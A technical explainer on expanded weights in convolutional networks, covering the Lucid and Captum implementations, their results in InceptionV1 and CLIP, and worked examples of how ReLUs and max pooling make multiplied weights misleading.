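Chris Olah's notebook accompanying *Visualizing Weights* uses Lucid and the TensorFlow framework. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote another notebook for Captum, an interpretability library for the PyTorch framework. Lucid's function is called `get_expanded_weights`. Captum's function originally had the same name, but became `extract_expanded_weights` after a reviewer objected that the old name suggested it only looked up a stored value.

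That change was part of a longer revision that ProGamerGov (2020), a contributor to Captum, proposed in December 2020. The reviewer merged it on 26 January 2021, nine days before the Distill article came out. The revision made the first two steps of the procedure optional when loading the model. One option replaces max-pooling layers with average pooling, and the other replaces ReLUs with empty layers. The second also replaces "redirected" ReLUs, which help with feature visualization by letting some of the gradient through even when a neuron is off. If redirected ReLUs stayed in the model, the result could be neither the product of the weights nor the network's real gradient.

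Captum's function returns an array with the shape [target channels, source channels, height, width]. Without cropping, the height and width match the source layer's grid. For a source in mixed3a and a target in mixed3b, each pair of neurons has 28×28 numbers, at most 25 of which can be nonzero.

The first version of the code sometimes cropped grids incorrectly. A grid with an even number of rows has no middle row, so a five-row block has one more row of padding on one side than on the other. ProGamerGov found that cropping a 14×14 grid to 5×5 cut off one row and one column of real weights and included padding in their place. The code cropped grids of 12, 16 and 28 cells a side correctly in tests. It halved the excess and rounded the result, and Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. For a 14×14 grid, 4.5 became 4, but the other grids gave 3.5, 5.5 and 11.5, which all round up. All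 the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e have 14×14 grids, so the error would have affected many of the connections that people want to examine. The reviewer suggested always rounding up, and ProGamerGov added a setting for which side to favour.

The reviewer also asked whether the results were identical to OpenAI's. ProGamerGov answered that they should be the same as Lucid's, but did not post a numerical comparison.

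Neither version is finished software. The maintainers of *Lucid* describe it as research code and don't support TensorFlow 2. The reviewer merged the Captum revision into a development branch called optim-wip, and Captum's *Pull requests* page lists several unmerged proposals for that branch from April and May 2022.

### From the array to a picture

For one neuron on mixed3b's 5×5 branch, the cropped result contains 256 grids of 25 numbers, with one grid for each neuron in mixed3a. The simplest approach is to look at the grids with the largest weights, next to feature visualizations of the neurons they belong to. To choose these grids, a researcher has to decide how to measure the size of a whole grid. For [1, 1, 2, −1, −1], the plain sum is 2, which is the effect of a source that is equally active at all five positions. The sum of squares is 8, and strong weights of opposite signs don't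 cancel in it as they can in the plain sum.

Alternatively, one can fix the offset and look at its 256 weights, which describe a combination of source neurons. Feature visualization can optimize an image to activate that combination, giving one picture for each of the 25 offsets. *Visualizing Weights* warns that a single picture can't represent an offset where the target responds to several very different things. ProGamerGov added instructions for both approaches to Captum's tutorial.

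A third option is to use non-negative matrix factorization to compress the 256 source channels into a few groups whose weights tend to vary together. With three groups, a researcher can display the weights in red, green and blue, much like first-layer weights. Voss and colleagues recommend this as a quick check that neurons have learned some spatial structure, although the colours don't show what the groups respond to.

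### What the replacements change

Because the replacements are optional in Captum, the same function can return four different things.

| ReLUs | Pooling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| replaced | average | The product of the weights, the same for every image |
| replaced | max | Every path through the convolutions counts, but only one cell in each pooling window, which depends on the image |
| kept | average | Only paths through active neurons count, and each pooling window spreads its weight evenly |
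| kept | max | The gradient for that image |

Keeping the ReLUs can change both the target's input and the gradient, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the source's activity at the five positions is [3, 2, 1, 0, 2] and there are no biases. A's three values are 2, 2 and −1, and B's central value is 1. Without ReLUs, the target receives 2 + 2 − 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. With them, the third cell of A is off, so the target receives 6. That cell's paths also disappear from the gradient, which changes from [1, 1, 2, −1, −1] to [1, 1, 1, −1, 0]. A different source pattern would turn off different cells. If the target's own ReLU is also kept and the target is off, the gradient is zero everywhere.

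Replacing a ReLU with a layer that does nothing treats every neuron as always on. Voss and colleagues describe their replacements as the closest linear operations, but the linear operation closest to a ReLU depends on its inputs. If a neuron's sum is distributed symmetrically around zero, the straight line that best fits the ReLU has a slope of 1/2.

The choice between slopes of 1 and 1/2 matters because paths through InceptionV1 pass through different numbers of ReLUs. If the number were the same for every path, the choice would only scale all the expanded weights by the same factor. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a's output, a path through the 1×1 branch passes through one ReLU, while a path through the 5×5 branch, which has a bottleneck, passes through two. Compared with a slope of 1, a slope of 1/2 therefore halves the weight of the 5×5 path relative to the 1×1 path.

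Replacing max pooling with average pooling doesn't change the total weight. Max pooling passes a gradient of 1 to the largest cell in the window, and average pooling passes 1/9 to each of the nine cells. The replacement therefore blurs the expanded weights, so some of the smoothness in a grid that crosses a pooling layer doesn't come from the trained weights. Keeping max pooling also has a drawback if the researcher runs a blank image through the network. Away from the edges, all the cells in a window then have the same value, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

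### Local response normalization

The two local response normalizations early in InceptionV1 are also non-linear. Products between mixed layers cross neither of them, but any product from conv2d2 or an earlier layer to a mixed layer crosses the normalization before maxpool1. Products from conv2d0 also cross the one after maxpool0.

If $a_i$ is a channel's activity before normalization and $N(i)$ is the set of channels around it, including the channel itself, the normalized activity is

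$$n_i = \frac{a_i}{D_i^{\beta}}, \qquad D_i = \kappa + \alpha \sum_{m \in N(i)} a_m^2,$$

where $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. For a channel $m$ in $N(i)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial n_i}{\partial a_m} = \frac{[i=m]}{D_i^{\beta}} - \frac{2\alpha\beta\, a_i a_m}{D_i^{\beta+1}},$$

where $[i=m]$ is 1 if the two channels are the same and 0 otherwise. The first term reduces each channel's weights by an amount that depends on the activity around it. The second adds connections between channels that are not in any stored weight tensor, and these are inhibitory when both channels have positive activity. Both terms change from image to image.

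Replacing the normalization with multiplication by a constant removes this dependence. Voss and colleagues say they ignored or replaced all non-linear operations, which would include the normalization, but they don't specify what they used in its place. ProGamerGov mentions only pooling and ReLUs in the description of the Captum revision. If the normalization remains in the model, the function's results for sources in conv2d2 or earlier are not pure products of weights, even with both options turned on. Using a blank image doesn't solve the problem, because biases can make channels active without any input.

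A researcher can check that everything between the source and the target is linear by calculating the expanded weights twice, with two very different images. If it is, the results will agree up to rounding error. This is safer than searching the model for nonlinear layers. Captum's tests included such a search, and the reviewer found that it missed a ReLU inside a submodule, which is a group of layers packaged as one.

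## What expanded weights showed in InceptionV1 and CLIP

Most published interpretations of expanded weights come from the team that wrote *Visualizing Weights* and the related articles on InceptionV1. Distill asked readers to treat the series as "early stage exploratory research". The team tested some interpretations with separate experiments but published only a picture for others.

### Connections across bottlenecks

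The researchers most often used the method for its shortest product, multiplying weights across the bottlenecks in mixed3a and mixed3b. They did this routinely, and not only for curve detectors. If a neuron was on the pooling branch, they repeated its weights across the pooling window. Many of the pictures described in the series simply as weights therefore show expanded weights.

For the curve detectors in mixed3b, the arc of positive weights from early curve detectors rotates with the detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues also noticed that when the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the late one's, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two line up better. The direct weights don't show this. A pattern that rotates in step across a whole family of neurons is unlikely to be an accident of the multiplication, so it is evidence that the arrangement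 of the weights is right, though not their sizes.

### A detector for the absence of colour

Tracing a neuron's weights back one more layer sometimes makes the neuron easier to understand. Neuron 208 of mixed3b responds to black and white at the centre of its patch. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all distinguish black-and-white from colour. Voss and colleagues calculated its expanded weights from conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, and displayed the eighteen largest. Together, these make the neuron respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

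Almost all the large weights into a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative, and they come from neurons that respond to colours. The detector excites neuron 208 through a positive weight. A negative weight times a positive weight is negative, so colour at the centre inhibits neuron 208 along each of these paths.

The sizes of the expanded weights are less certain. A black-and-white detector works roughly like the logical expression "not (red or green or blue)", because a single strong colour can turn it off. Adding a second colour then changes nothing, but the expanded weights subtract a further amount for each colour. Voss and colleagues used neuron 208 to illustrate the method and did not report testing it on images.

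### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) did much more to check its interpretation of fifteen neurons in mixed3a, which it called high-low frequency detectors. Each one fires when one side of its patch has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurry (low spatial frequency), as often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The paper used expanded weights to work out how the network builds these detectors.

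The weights from conv2d2 to neuron 110 of mixed3a suggested that the detectors all use the same unoriented texture neurons and differ only in where they place them, rather than each combining earlier neurons that already have the right orientation. Most of the source neurons either excited neuron 110 on the left and inhibited it on the right, or did the opposite. The other detectors had the same two groups of sources, arranged at different angles.

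To check that these groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, the method behind the red, green and blue pictures of weights. It approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. Since the parts can only add up and never cancel, they are often easier to interpret than the parts that other factorizations produce. The researchers used a one-sided version, in which only the table for the source channels has to be non-negative:

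$$E[c,i,k] \approx \sum_{f=1}^{2} A[i,f]\; S[f,c,k], \qquad A[i,f] \ge 0$$

Here $A$ shows how much each conv2d2 neuron $i$ belongs to factor $f$, and $S$ shows whether that factor excites or inhibits detector $k$ at offset $c$. The factorization was applied to six detectors, each with a 3×3 grid for each of 192 source channels. The full table therefore has 192 × 9 × 6 = 10,368 expanded weights, while $A$ and $S$ together have 384 + 108 = 492 numbers.

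The researchers optimized an image for each factor, and one image showed generic fine texture while the other showed generic coarse texture. Several neurons contribute to each factor, with the five largest contributions between 0.55 and 0.93 for the high-frequency factor and between 0.34 and 0.44 for the low-frequency factor. Where one factor excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and the two patterns are close to mirror images. The researchers repeated the analysis one layer further back, from conv2d1, and again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor.

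They wrote that removing the non-linearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but that it gives a reasonable idea of how the source would have affected the target if the neurons in between had fired. They also ran tests that didn't depend on the approximation. In one, they showed the network artificial patterns of different frequencies, rotated to many angles, and measured the response of each factor. The responses depended on the frequency and mostly not on the angle, as the second design requires. In a separate test of the detectors themselves, each one responded mainly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle.

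Another concern was that the bottleneck had produced the two factors. A bottleneck followed by a 3×3 convolution is already a product of two smaller tables, and Schubert and colleagues thought this might partly explain why the factors were so clear. The rank limit can't be the reason, because the bottleneck on this branch has 96 channels, while the table for six detectors has only 54 columns and therefore a rank of at most 54. Schubert and colleagues also found similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers without this bottleneck. This is probably the best evidence that the pattern isn't a side effect of multiplying weights.

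Neuron 181 of conv2d2 unexpectedly contributes to neuron 70 of mixed3a like any other member of the high-frequency group. Neuron 181 responds to a contrast between two textures, so it already has a spatial structure. If neuron 70 used that structure, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they don't.

These tests support the description of the factors and of the detectors. The estimate of how strongly the two are connected still depends on the multiplied weights, because Schubert and colleagues did not report changing a factor's activity and measuring how a detector responded. This matters because multiplied weights can miss a real influence, as they do at the next step up the network. High-low frequency detectors mainly feed boundary detectors such as neuron 345 of mixed3b, which respond to fine texture on either side, so the multiplied weights cancel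 out even though the influence is real.

### Smooth patterns over several layers

Expanded weights across several layers often form smooth, rounded shapes that Voss and colleagues compared to electron orbitals. Their example was the expanded weights from conv2d1 to neuron 268 of mixed3b. They said this neuron was typical and that they hadn't picked it for its appearance. They didn't know how to interpret the shapes, but thought the shapes suggested rich spatial structure on the scale of several layers.

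At least some of the smoothness comes from the arithmetic. Neuron 268 is on the 3×3 branch of mixed3b, judging by its place in the list of channels, so its grid on conv2d1 is up to 17 cells wide. Average pooling at maxpool1 blurs the weights, and they tend to fade towards the edges because fewer paths lead there.

Even the lobes of opposite sign don't need a complicated explanation. In the one-dimensional example, the paths through A gave [1, 1, 0, −1, −1]. Combining that with [1, 1, 1] once more gives

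$$[1,\; 2,\; 2,\; 0,\; -2,\; -2,\; -1].$$

This already has a smooth positive lobe and a smooth negative one. Calculating the same product for an untrained copy of the network, or for a trained one with its weights shuffled, could show how much of the pattern in neuron 268 came from training. Voss and colleagues reported neither comparison.

### Curve detectors built by hand

Another way to test an interpretation is to build a network from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial network that detects curves with weights set by hand instead of by training. Olah built the first version and Cammarata extended it. In the slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. He presented this as one answer to how the researchers knew they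 weren't fooling themselves. His other answer was that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks from the original network made it misclassify animals that face right.

In Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the algorithm starts with Gabor filters, neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. These combine into rough lines, then lines and early curves, and finally full curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. Each family of neurons contains rotated copies of nearly the same neuron, so understanding one copy is enough to work out the rest. Shah estimated that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

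According to Shah, the hand-built circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and its author set them without looking at the original network's weights. Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors on artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, and found that the hand-built detectors approximated the originals. But unlike the originals, they weren't robust to colours and textures. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah called this the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered.

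Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the project as a typical case of explaining a mechanism by taking it apart. In biology and neuroscience, researchers sometimes then build a model from the parts they have identified. If the model works, the parts and their arrangement are enough to produce the behaviour.

Building the network by hand tests the algorithm that the researchers read from the weights, but it tests the expanded weights only indirectly. The hand-built network reproduces the general arrangement of excitation and inhibition, so if the expanded weights had the right signs but were all twice as large as they should be, someone could still learn the right algorithm from them and build a network that works. A match between outputs also doesn't prove that the original network has no other inputs that matter. Olah and colleagues had acknowledged that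 the curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Testing the expanded weights directly would require removing an early curve detector from InceptionV1 and comparing the change in a late one with the change predicted from the weights.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) supports the general account of how networks detect curves. Using another method, it found a similar progression from lines to curves in vision transformers, which have a very different architecture. But other findings cast doubt on treating each neuron as a unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve features at orientations where no single neuron is a curve detector. It also found that neuron 376 of mixed3b, a boundary detector that receives input from high-low frequency detectors, combines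 a general boundary feature with one specific to fur. An expanded weight into this neuron therefore can't show which of the two features it contributes to.

### Expanded weights in CLIP

In 2021, a student project that Chelsea Voss mentored applied the method to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. Some CLIP neurons respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The students wanted to know how the network combines such different inputs in one neuron. They studied the residual network (ResNet) that forms the image half of a small version of CLIP.

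A residual network is a series of blocks. Each block passes its input through a few convolutions, adds the result to the original input, and applies a ReLU to the sum. For channel $i$,

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}\big(x_i + f_i(x)\big),$$

where $x_i$ arrives by the identity route (the channel's own earlier value, unchanged) and $f_i(x)$ by the convolutional route. If we ignore the ReLUs and write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the multiplied weights inside two successive blocks, the expanded weights across both are

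$$(I + W_2)(I + W_1) = I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2 W_1.$$

The four terms correspond to the four ways of using or skipping each block. Every additional block doubles the number of terms.

The students examined the two routes separately. Their clearest example was channel 2, one of 2,048 in the last layer. It responds to pictures of hats and to words including "cap". The channel's earlier value, on the identity route, responds to ordinary pictures of hats. The neuron on the convolutional route responds mainly to trucks and swear words, and less strongly to hats. This suggested that the channel gets its sensitivity to swear words from the last block.

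They then used expanded weights to look at earlier layers, ranking the sources by the overall size of their grids. The table shows the strongest connections they found for two neurons on the convolutional route, one in the last block and one in the block before it.

| Target responds to | Strongest positive sources | Strongest negative sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hats, especially woollen ones (earlier block) | domes; clothes racks or aisles | sombreros; boots |
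| Trucks, swear words and some hats (last block) | skateboarders; cruise ships | a neuron with no clear meaning; "computer chips" |

A plausible explanation for the first row is that domes contribute roundness and the negative weights rule out other kinds of clothing. The second row is harder to explain, because the "computer chip" neuron also responds to wind turbines, oil and shipping containers, and the students said they didn't know what the inhibitory neurons were for. This evidence is weak compared with the high-low frequency detectors, because the students had no prediction to test and people can usually find some explanation for a few loosely named neurons.

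The students also looked at the distribution of expanded weights from one neuron to all the neurons in a later layer. When the later layer was the last convolutional layer, the further back the source neuron was, the fewer of its weights were close to zero, and the weights tended to form two clusters, one positive and one negative. The students took this to mean that early neurons are more versatile. When they fixed the source and varied the target layer, they expected the two clusters to appear gradually, but the clusters appeared only at the last convolutional layer. The sample was small, and without the same histograms for an untrained network it is hard to know whether training produced the pattern.

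To find out how much each route mattered, the students used activations. They took the optimized image for a channel in the last layer, ran it through the network, and calculated the identity route's share of the total:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{x_i}{x_i + f_i(x)}$$

In about 86% of the channels, the identity route supplied more than 90% of the total. The students concluded that channels that combine two ideas are the exception in this part of the network. In one channel, the identity route supplied 99.66% of the total, and the photographs that activated the channel most strongly all showed the written word "you", which came from that route. The channel had seemed to combine the word with pictures of bloody wounds, from the convolutional route.

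The students were unsure about this measure because it depends on an artificial image. The optimization changes the image in whatever way raises the sum fastest, so it may strengthen one route and leave the other almost unused, even if both are active on photographs. The share is also hard to interpret when the two routes oppose each other. If the identity route contributes 5 and the convolutional route −1, the identity route's share is 125%. They wanted to repeat the measurement on the 100 photographs that activate each channel most strongly and average the results.

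## How ReLUs and max pooling make the products misleading

Expanded weights couldn't have answered the CLIP students' last question, how much each route matters, because they include every path at full strength, even if a ReLU blocks it on most images. The same objection applies to any product that crosses a ReLU. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review, warns that hidden-layer weights may mislead because non-linear activations lie between the convolutions, and says this is why the creators of AlexNet displayed only its first-layer weights. The review also objects to using feature visualizations as labels, because they can be hard to interpret themselves and the problem just moves "from weights to features". That difficulty affects single weights as much as products, whereas the error from ReLUs comes from the multiplication, and we can calculate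 it.

### The gradient as a sum over open paths

On any one image, each ReLU between the source and the target is either on or off. As long as none switches, this part of the network is linear. *Tapping into the Black Box* (2025) describes ReLU networks as piecewise affine functions (many linear pieces, each with a constant added) whose gradients run only through the active neurons.

For a path $p$, let $W_p$ be the product of the weights along it, and let $G_p(x)$ be the product of its gates on image $x$. $G_p(x)$ is 1 if every neuron on the path fires and 0 if any of them doesn't. The chain-rule sum from Tsang and colleagues' proof then becomes

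$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial s}(x) = \sum_p W_p\, G_p(x).$$

Here $t$ is the target's sum before its own ReLU. Applying that ReLU would only multiply the whole result by 0 or 1. In a convolutional network, a channel has a separate gate at every position, so a path is defined partly by the positions it goes through.

Setting every gate to 1 gives the expanded weight, $E = \sum_p W_p$. Averaging over images instead gives the expected gradient,

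$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial t}{\partial s}\right] = \sum_p \pi_p W_p,$$

where $\pi_p$ is the fraction of images on which all the gates on path $p$ are open at once.

Suppose that every path has $k$ gates, that each gate is open on a fraction $q$ of the images, and that the gates open independently. Then $\pi_p = q^k$ for every path, and the expected gradient is $q^k E$. The expanded weights therefore have the right signs and proportions, and only their common scale is wrong. With three gates each open half the time, the expected gradient is one eighth of the expanded weight.

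These conditions are stricter than necessary. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of $\pi_p$ over all paths, then

$$\sum_p \pi_p W_p = \bar\pi E + \sum_p (\pi_p - \bar\pi)\, W_p.$$

The last term is the error. It is zero whenever the products of the paths are uncorrelated with how often the paths are open.

Whether random errors average out over hundreds of thousands of paths depends on the signs of the products. If most products have the same sign, $E$ grows in proportion to the number of paths, while the error grows only with the square root of that number. If positive and negative products are equally common, both grow with the square root. The typical error as a fraction of $\bar\pi E$ is then the standard deviation of $\pi_p$ divided by its average. This ratio doesn't shrink as paths are added, so the error can stay large if some paths are open ten times as often as others.

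### Unequal and dependent gates

Neurons in a trained network don't all fire equally often. In the small network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, this alone caused the gap between $x_1$'s average gradient of 4 and its signed product of 2. Mak and Blanning's average slopes corrected the error.

When a path has two or more gates, the neurons' firing rates alone don't determine the expected gradient. Suppose a source excites neuron A with a weight of 1. A excites B with a weight of 1 and inhibits C with a weight of −1, and both B and C have a weight of 1 into the target. The two paths have products of 1 and −1, so the expanded weight is 0. Now let A, B and C each fire on half of the images. If their gates were independent, each path would be open on a quarter of the images, and the expected gradient would also be 0. But A makes B more likely to fire and C less likely. If B fires on 60% of the images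 on which A fires, and C on 40%, the paths are open on 30% and 20% of all images, and the expected gradient is 0.1.

This kind of error is systematic. An excitatory weight between two intermediate neurons helps to open the second neuron's ReLU, and an inhibitory weight helps to close it. Paths with an inhibitory weight between intermediate neurons should therefore tend to be open less often than the firing rates suggest, so expanded weights will tend to exaggerate the effect of these paths.

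InceptionV1 doesn't meet the conditions even if all its gates are independent and open equally often, because paths through different branches cross different numbers of ReLUs. Of the 412,672 paths from a conv2d2 neuron to a curve detector in mixed3b, 3,072 go through the 1×1 branch or the pooling branch of mixed3a and cross two ReLUs before the detector's sum. The other 409,600 cross three, because they also go through a bottleneck in mixed3a that has its own ReLU.

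This can reverse the sign of a connection. If the products of the two-gate paths add up to 1 and those of the three-gate paths to −2, the expanded weight is −1. The expected gradient is

$$q^2 \times 1 + q^3 \times (-2) = q^2(1 - 2q),$$

which is positive for any $q$ below one half. A source that excites the target on average would appear to inhibit it.

A partial solution is to replace each ReLU with multiplication by $q$ instead of an empty layer. Measuring how often each channel fires and multiplying by that frequency would be better, but this requires images and still treats the gates as independent. A correction matters more in residual networks such as the image half of CLIP, because the identity route through a block crosses only the ReLU at the end, while the convolutional route also crosses the ReLUs between its convolutions.

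*Nonlinear Advantage* (2023) introduced average path length, the average number of non-linear units that an input passes through before it leaves the final layer. To reduce this number in trained networks, the researchers replaced every ReLU with a unit that has an adjustable slope for negative inputs, one slope per channel, and added a penalty that pushed the slopes towards 1. A channel whose slope reaches 1 is linear, so weights multiplied across it are exact. A network could learn to do without many of its ReLUs this way, but it adapted while its units became linear. Expanded weights replace the ReLUs of a finished network all at once, so this result isn't evidence that the network's present weights can be multiplied across them.

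### Boundary detector 345

*Visualizing Weights*, by the researchers who named the method, also gives a counterexample. Neuron 345 of mixed3b is a boundary detector. High-low frequency detectors that face in opposite directions both excite it, so it fires whether the fine texture is on the left or the right of a boundary.

Fine texture on one side of a high-low frequency detector usually excites it, and fine texture on the other side inhibits it. Fine texture at any given position therefore excites the detectors that face one way and inhibits those that face the other way. The multiplied weights add up both sets of paths, which cancel. Voss and colleagues illustrate this with neuron 89 of conv2d2, which has strong weights to the high-low frequency detectors but whose expanded weights to neuron 345 nearly cancel. High frequencies two layers back can excite or inhibit the boundary detector,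 depending on the rest of the image, but someone looking only at the expanded weights would conclude that they do neither.

A network with two inputs and two intermediate neurons is enough to reproduce the problem. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right. Neuron A fires when there is more on the left, B fires when there is more on the right, and the target adds them together:

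$$t = \text{ReLU}(L - R) + \text{ReLU}(R - L) = |L - R|.$$

$L$ has a weight of 1 into A and −1 into B, and A and B each have a weight of 1 into the target. The expanded weight from $L$ is therefore 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and the same is true for $R$. The network measures how much the two sides differ, but without its ReLUs it would output zero for every image.

| $L$ | $R$ | Target | Gradient for $L$ | Change in target if $L$ is set to 0 |
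|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

When only A fires, the gradient for $L$ is 1, and when only B fires, it is −1. If A alone fires on 90% of images and B alone on the other 10%, the expected gradient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the expanded weight is 0. The difference comes entirely from the unequal firing rates.

If A and B each fire on half of the images, the expected gradient is also 0. This is probably closer to how neuron 345 really behaves, because there is no obvious reason for photographs to have more fine texture on one side than the other. The expanded weight would then be a good estimate of the expected gradient, but still a poor guide to what the boundary detector does, because the average size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, would be 1.

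Ablating $L$ by setting it to zero lowers the target by 0.75 on average over the four images in the table, even though the average gradient is 0. There tends to be more texture on the left in images where it excites the target than in images where it inhibits the target, so ablation mostly removes excitation.

Voss and colleagues showed their counterexample as a picture of weights and didn't report gradients or ablations for neurons 89 and 345. The picture shows that the weights cancel, but they didn't measure how strong the hidden influence is on photographs.

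### Finding cancellation in the weights

A researcher can at least tell from the weights where cancellation is possible. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive path products, and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The expanded weight is $P - N$. Since gates can only remove paths, the gradient on any image lies between $-N$ and $P$.

Both numbers are easy to calculate from the product, which is $P - N$, and the absolute-weight bound of Tsang and colleagues, which is $P + N$. Calculating the bound takes one more backward pass through the linear copy of the network, with every weight replaced by its absolute value. $P$ is then half the sum of the bound and the product, and $N$ is half their difference. In the earlier network, where the product was 2 and the bound was 10, this gives $P = 6$ and $N = 4$. These match the gradients in that network, which are 6 when only A fires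 and −4 when only B does.

For the boundary detector with inputs $L$ and $R$, the product is 0 and the bound is 2, so $P$ and $N$ are both 1. If a source had no connection to the target, $P$ and $N$ would both be 0. If $N$ is 0 and $P$ isn't, no combination of gates can turn excitation into inhibition, so the sign of the expanded weight is reliable on every image where the source has any effect.

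In InceptionV1, though, such clear cases may be rare over several layers. Hundreds of thousands of paths will usually include many of each sign, and $P$ and $N$ may both be far larger than their difference. The range from $-N$ to $P$ also allows for combinations of gates that no image produces. The range is more useful for short products, such as those that cross a single bottleneck. On mixed3b's 5×5 branch, for example, there are at most 32 paths from one source neuron at one offset.

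### Replacing a maximum with an average

Max pooling also selects paths, because it takes a maximum over a window much as a ReLU takes the maximum of zero and its input. *Tapping into the Black Box* leaves max pooling out of its analysis, but notes that the same arguments probably apply because of this similarity.

In the formula for the gradient, each cell of a 3×3 max-pooling window has a gate, and only the gate of the cell with the largest value is open. Average pooling replaces all nine gates with 1/9. This is the correct average if each cell has the largest value equally often, and if which cell has it is independent of the gates outside the window. These assumptions are similar to the one about ReLUs and fail for similar reasons.

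ProGamerGov described average-pooling layers in the Captum revision as the linear "equivalents" of max-pooling layers, but their outputs can differ widely. If one cell in a nine-cell window has an activity of 9 and the rest have none, the maximum is 9 and the average is 1. If all nine cells have an activity of 2, both are 2. Max pooling therefore responds more to the isolated strong signal than to the weak one that fills the window, and average pooling does the reverse.

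The error can be worse if the weights before the pooling layer have mixed signs. Consider a one-dimensional channel that detects fine stripes, with weights [1, −2, 1] from the source, followed by pooling over three cells. With average pooling and no ReLU, the expanded weights are

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[1,\; -1,\; 0,\; -1,\; 1].$$

The middle weight of −2 has disappeared because the pooling layer adds it to the 1 on either side. The table compares this product with max pooling for four patterns of source activity.

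| Source activity | Channel's three values | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes: [0, 1, 0, 1, 0] | −2, 2, −2 | 2 | −2/3 |
| One active cell: [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] | 1, −2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge: [0, 0, 0, 1, 1] | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform: [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channel responds most strongly to stripes, but the expanded weights make stripes look inhibitory. Max pooling picks the position where the stripes line up with the weights, while average pooling also includes the positions where they don't. Keeping the ReLU before the pooling layer would turn the two negative values into zeros. The average for stripes would then be 2/3, which has the right sign but is only a third of the maximum.

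In InceptionV1, this affects products from conv2d1 or earlier to any mixed layer, because the path passes through the convolution and ReLU of conv2d2 and then maxpool1. Neurons that respond to fine texture are the most susceptible, because their input weights are likely to alternate in sign over short distances. The lobes in the expanded weights from conv2d1 to neuron 268 of mixed3b may therefore be smooth partly because alternating weights have cancelled.

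With max pooling, ablating a source can also have less effect than its gradient suggests. If two cells have activities of 9 and 8, the gradient for the first is 1, but setting that cell to zero lowers the maximum only from 9 to 8. The expanded weight of 1/9 happens to predict this drop exactly. If the activities were 9 and 0, it would still predict a drop of 1, but the actual drop would be 9.

### Putting the gates back

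Voss and colleagues suggested three techniques for connections like the one into neuron 345 but left the details for a future article. All three techniques use gradients of the real network, with its ReLUs and pooling in place.

One approach is to find the best-case gradient, the largest gradient between the two neurons that any input can produce. For $L$ in the small boundary detector it is 1, and the worst case is −1, so a researcher would see that both excitation and inhibition are possible. But the best case doesn't show how often such a gradient occurs. It could occur on half of all photographs or on one in a million, and the image that produces it might not resemble a photograph at all.

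The best case is also hard to find. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the gradient stays constant until a gate switches, so a small change to the image almost never changes the gradient. An optimizer that adjusts the image, as in feature visualization, therefore has no slope to follow. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth approximations would provide a slope, but the result would then apply to a slightly different network. $P$ gives an upper limit quickly, but some of the paths it includes may never be open at the same time.

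Another technique is to calculate the gradient for a particular example. This takes a single backward pass, but the gradient is only a local slope. In the table for the boundary detector, the image with $L = 3$ and $R = 1$ has a gradient of 1, which predicts that setting $L$ to zero lowers the target by 3. The target actually falls by 1, because B turns on once $L$ drops below $R$. Gradients through many layers are also noisy, as *Tapping into the Black Box* points out. And the gradient for one image doesn't reveal the contexts in which the connection has the opposite sign.

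Despite these limits, researchers still use gradients on particular inputs to trace circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that does this for the neurons of language models. They found that these neurons were as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which suggests that gradients between individual neurons may be worth interpreting. But a circuit traced this way describes the inputs it was traced on, whereas expanded weights are meant to describe a connection in general.

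The third suggestion was to factor the gradient over many examples to find the main cases. A researcher would put each image's gradient in a row of a table, then approximate the rows as combinations of a few patterns. For the small boundary detector, each row is the gradient for $L$ and $R$, which is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If each image can use the patterns only in positive amounts, as in one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, the method needs two patterns, one for each direction. If negative amounts are also allowed, one pattern describes the table perfectly, because (−1, 1) is −1 times (1, −1), but the factorization doesn't separate the two cases.

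Such a factorization preserves much more than an average does, but its results depend on the choice of images and the number of patterns, and it may miss rare cases. It also takes a lot of data. Judging by its place in the list of channels, neuron 345 is on mixed3b's 5×5 branch, so its gradient has up to 69,312 entries in conv2d2. A thousand images would give a table of about 69 million numbers.

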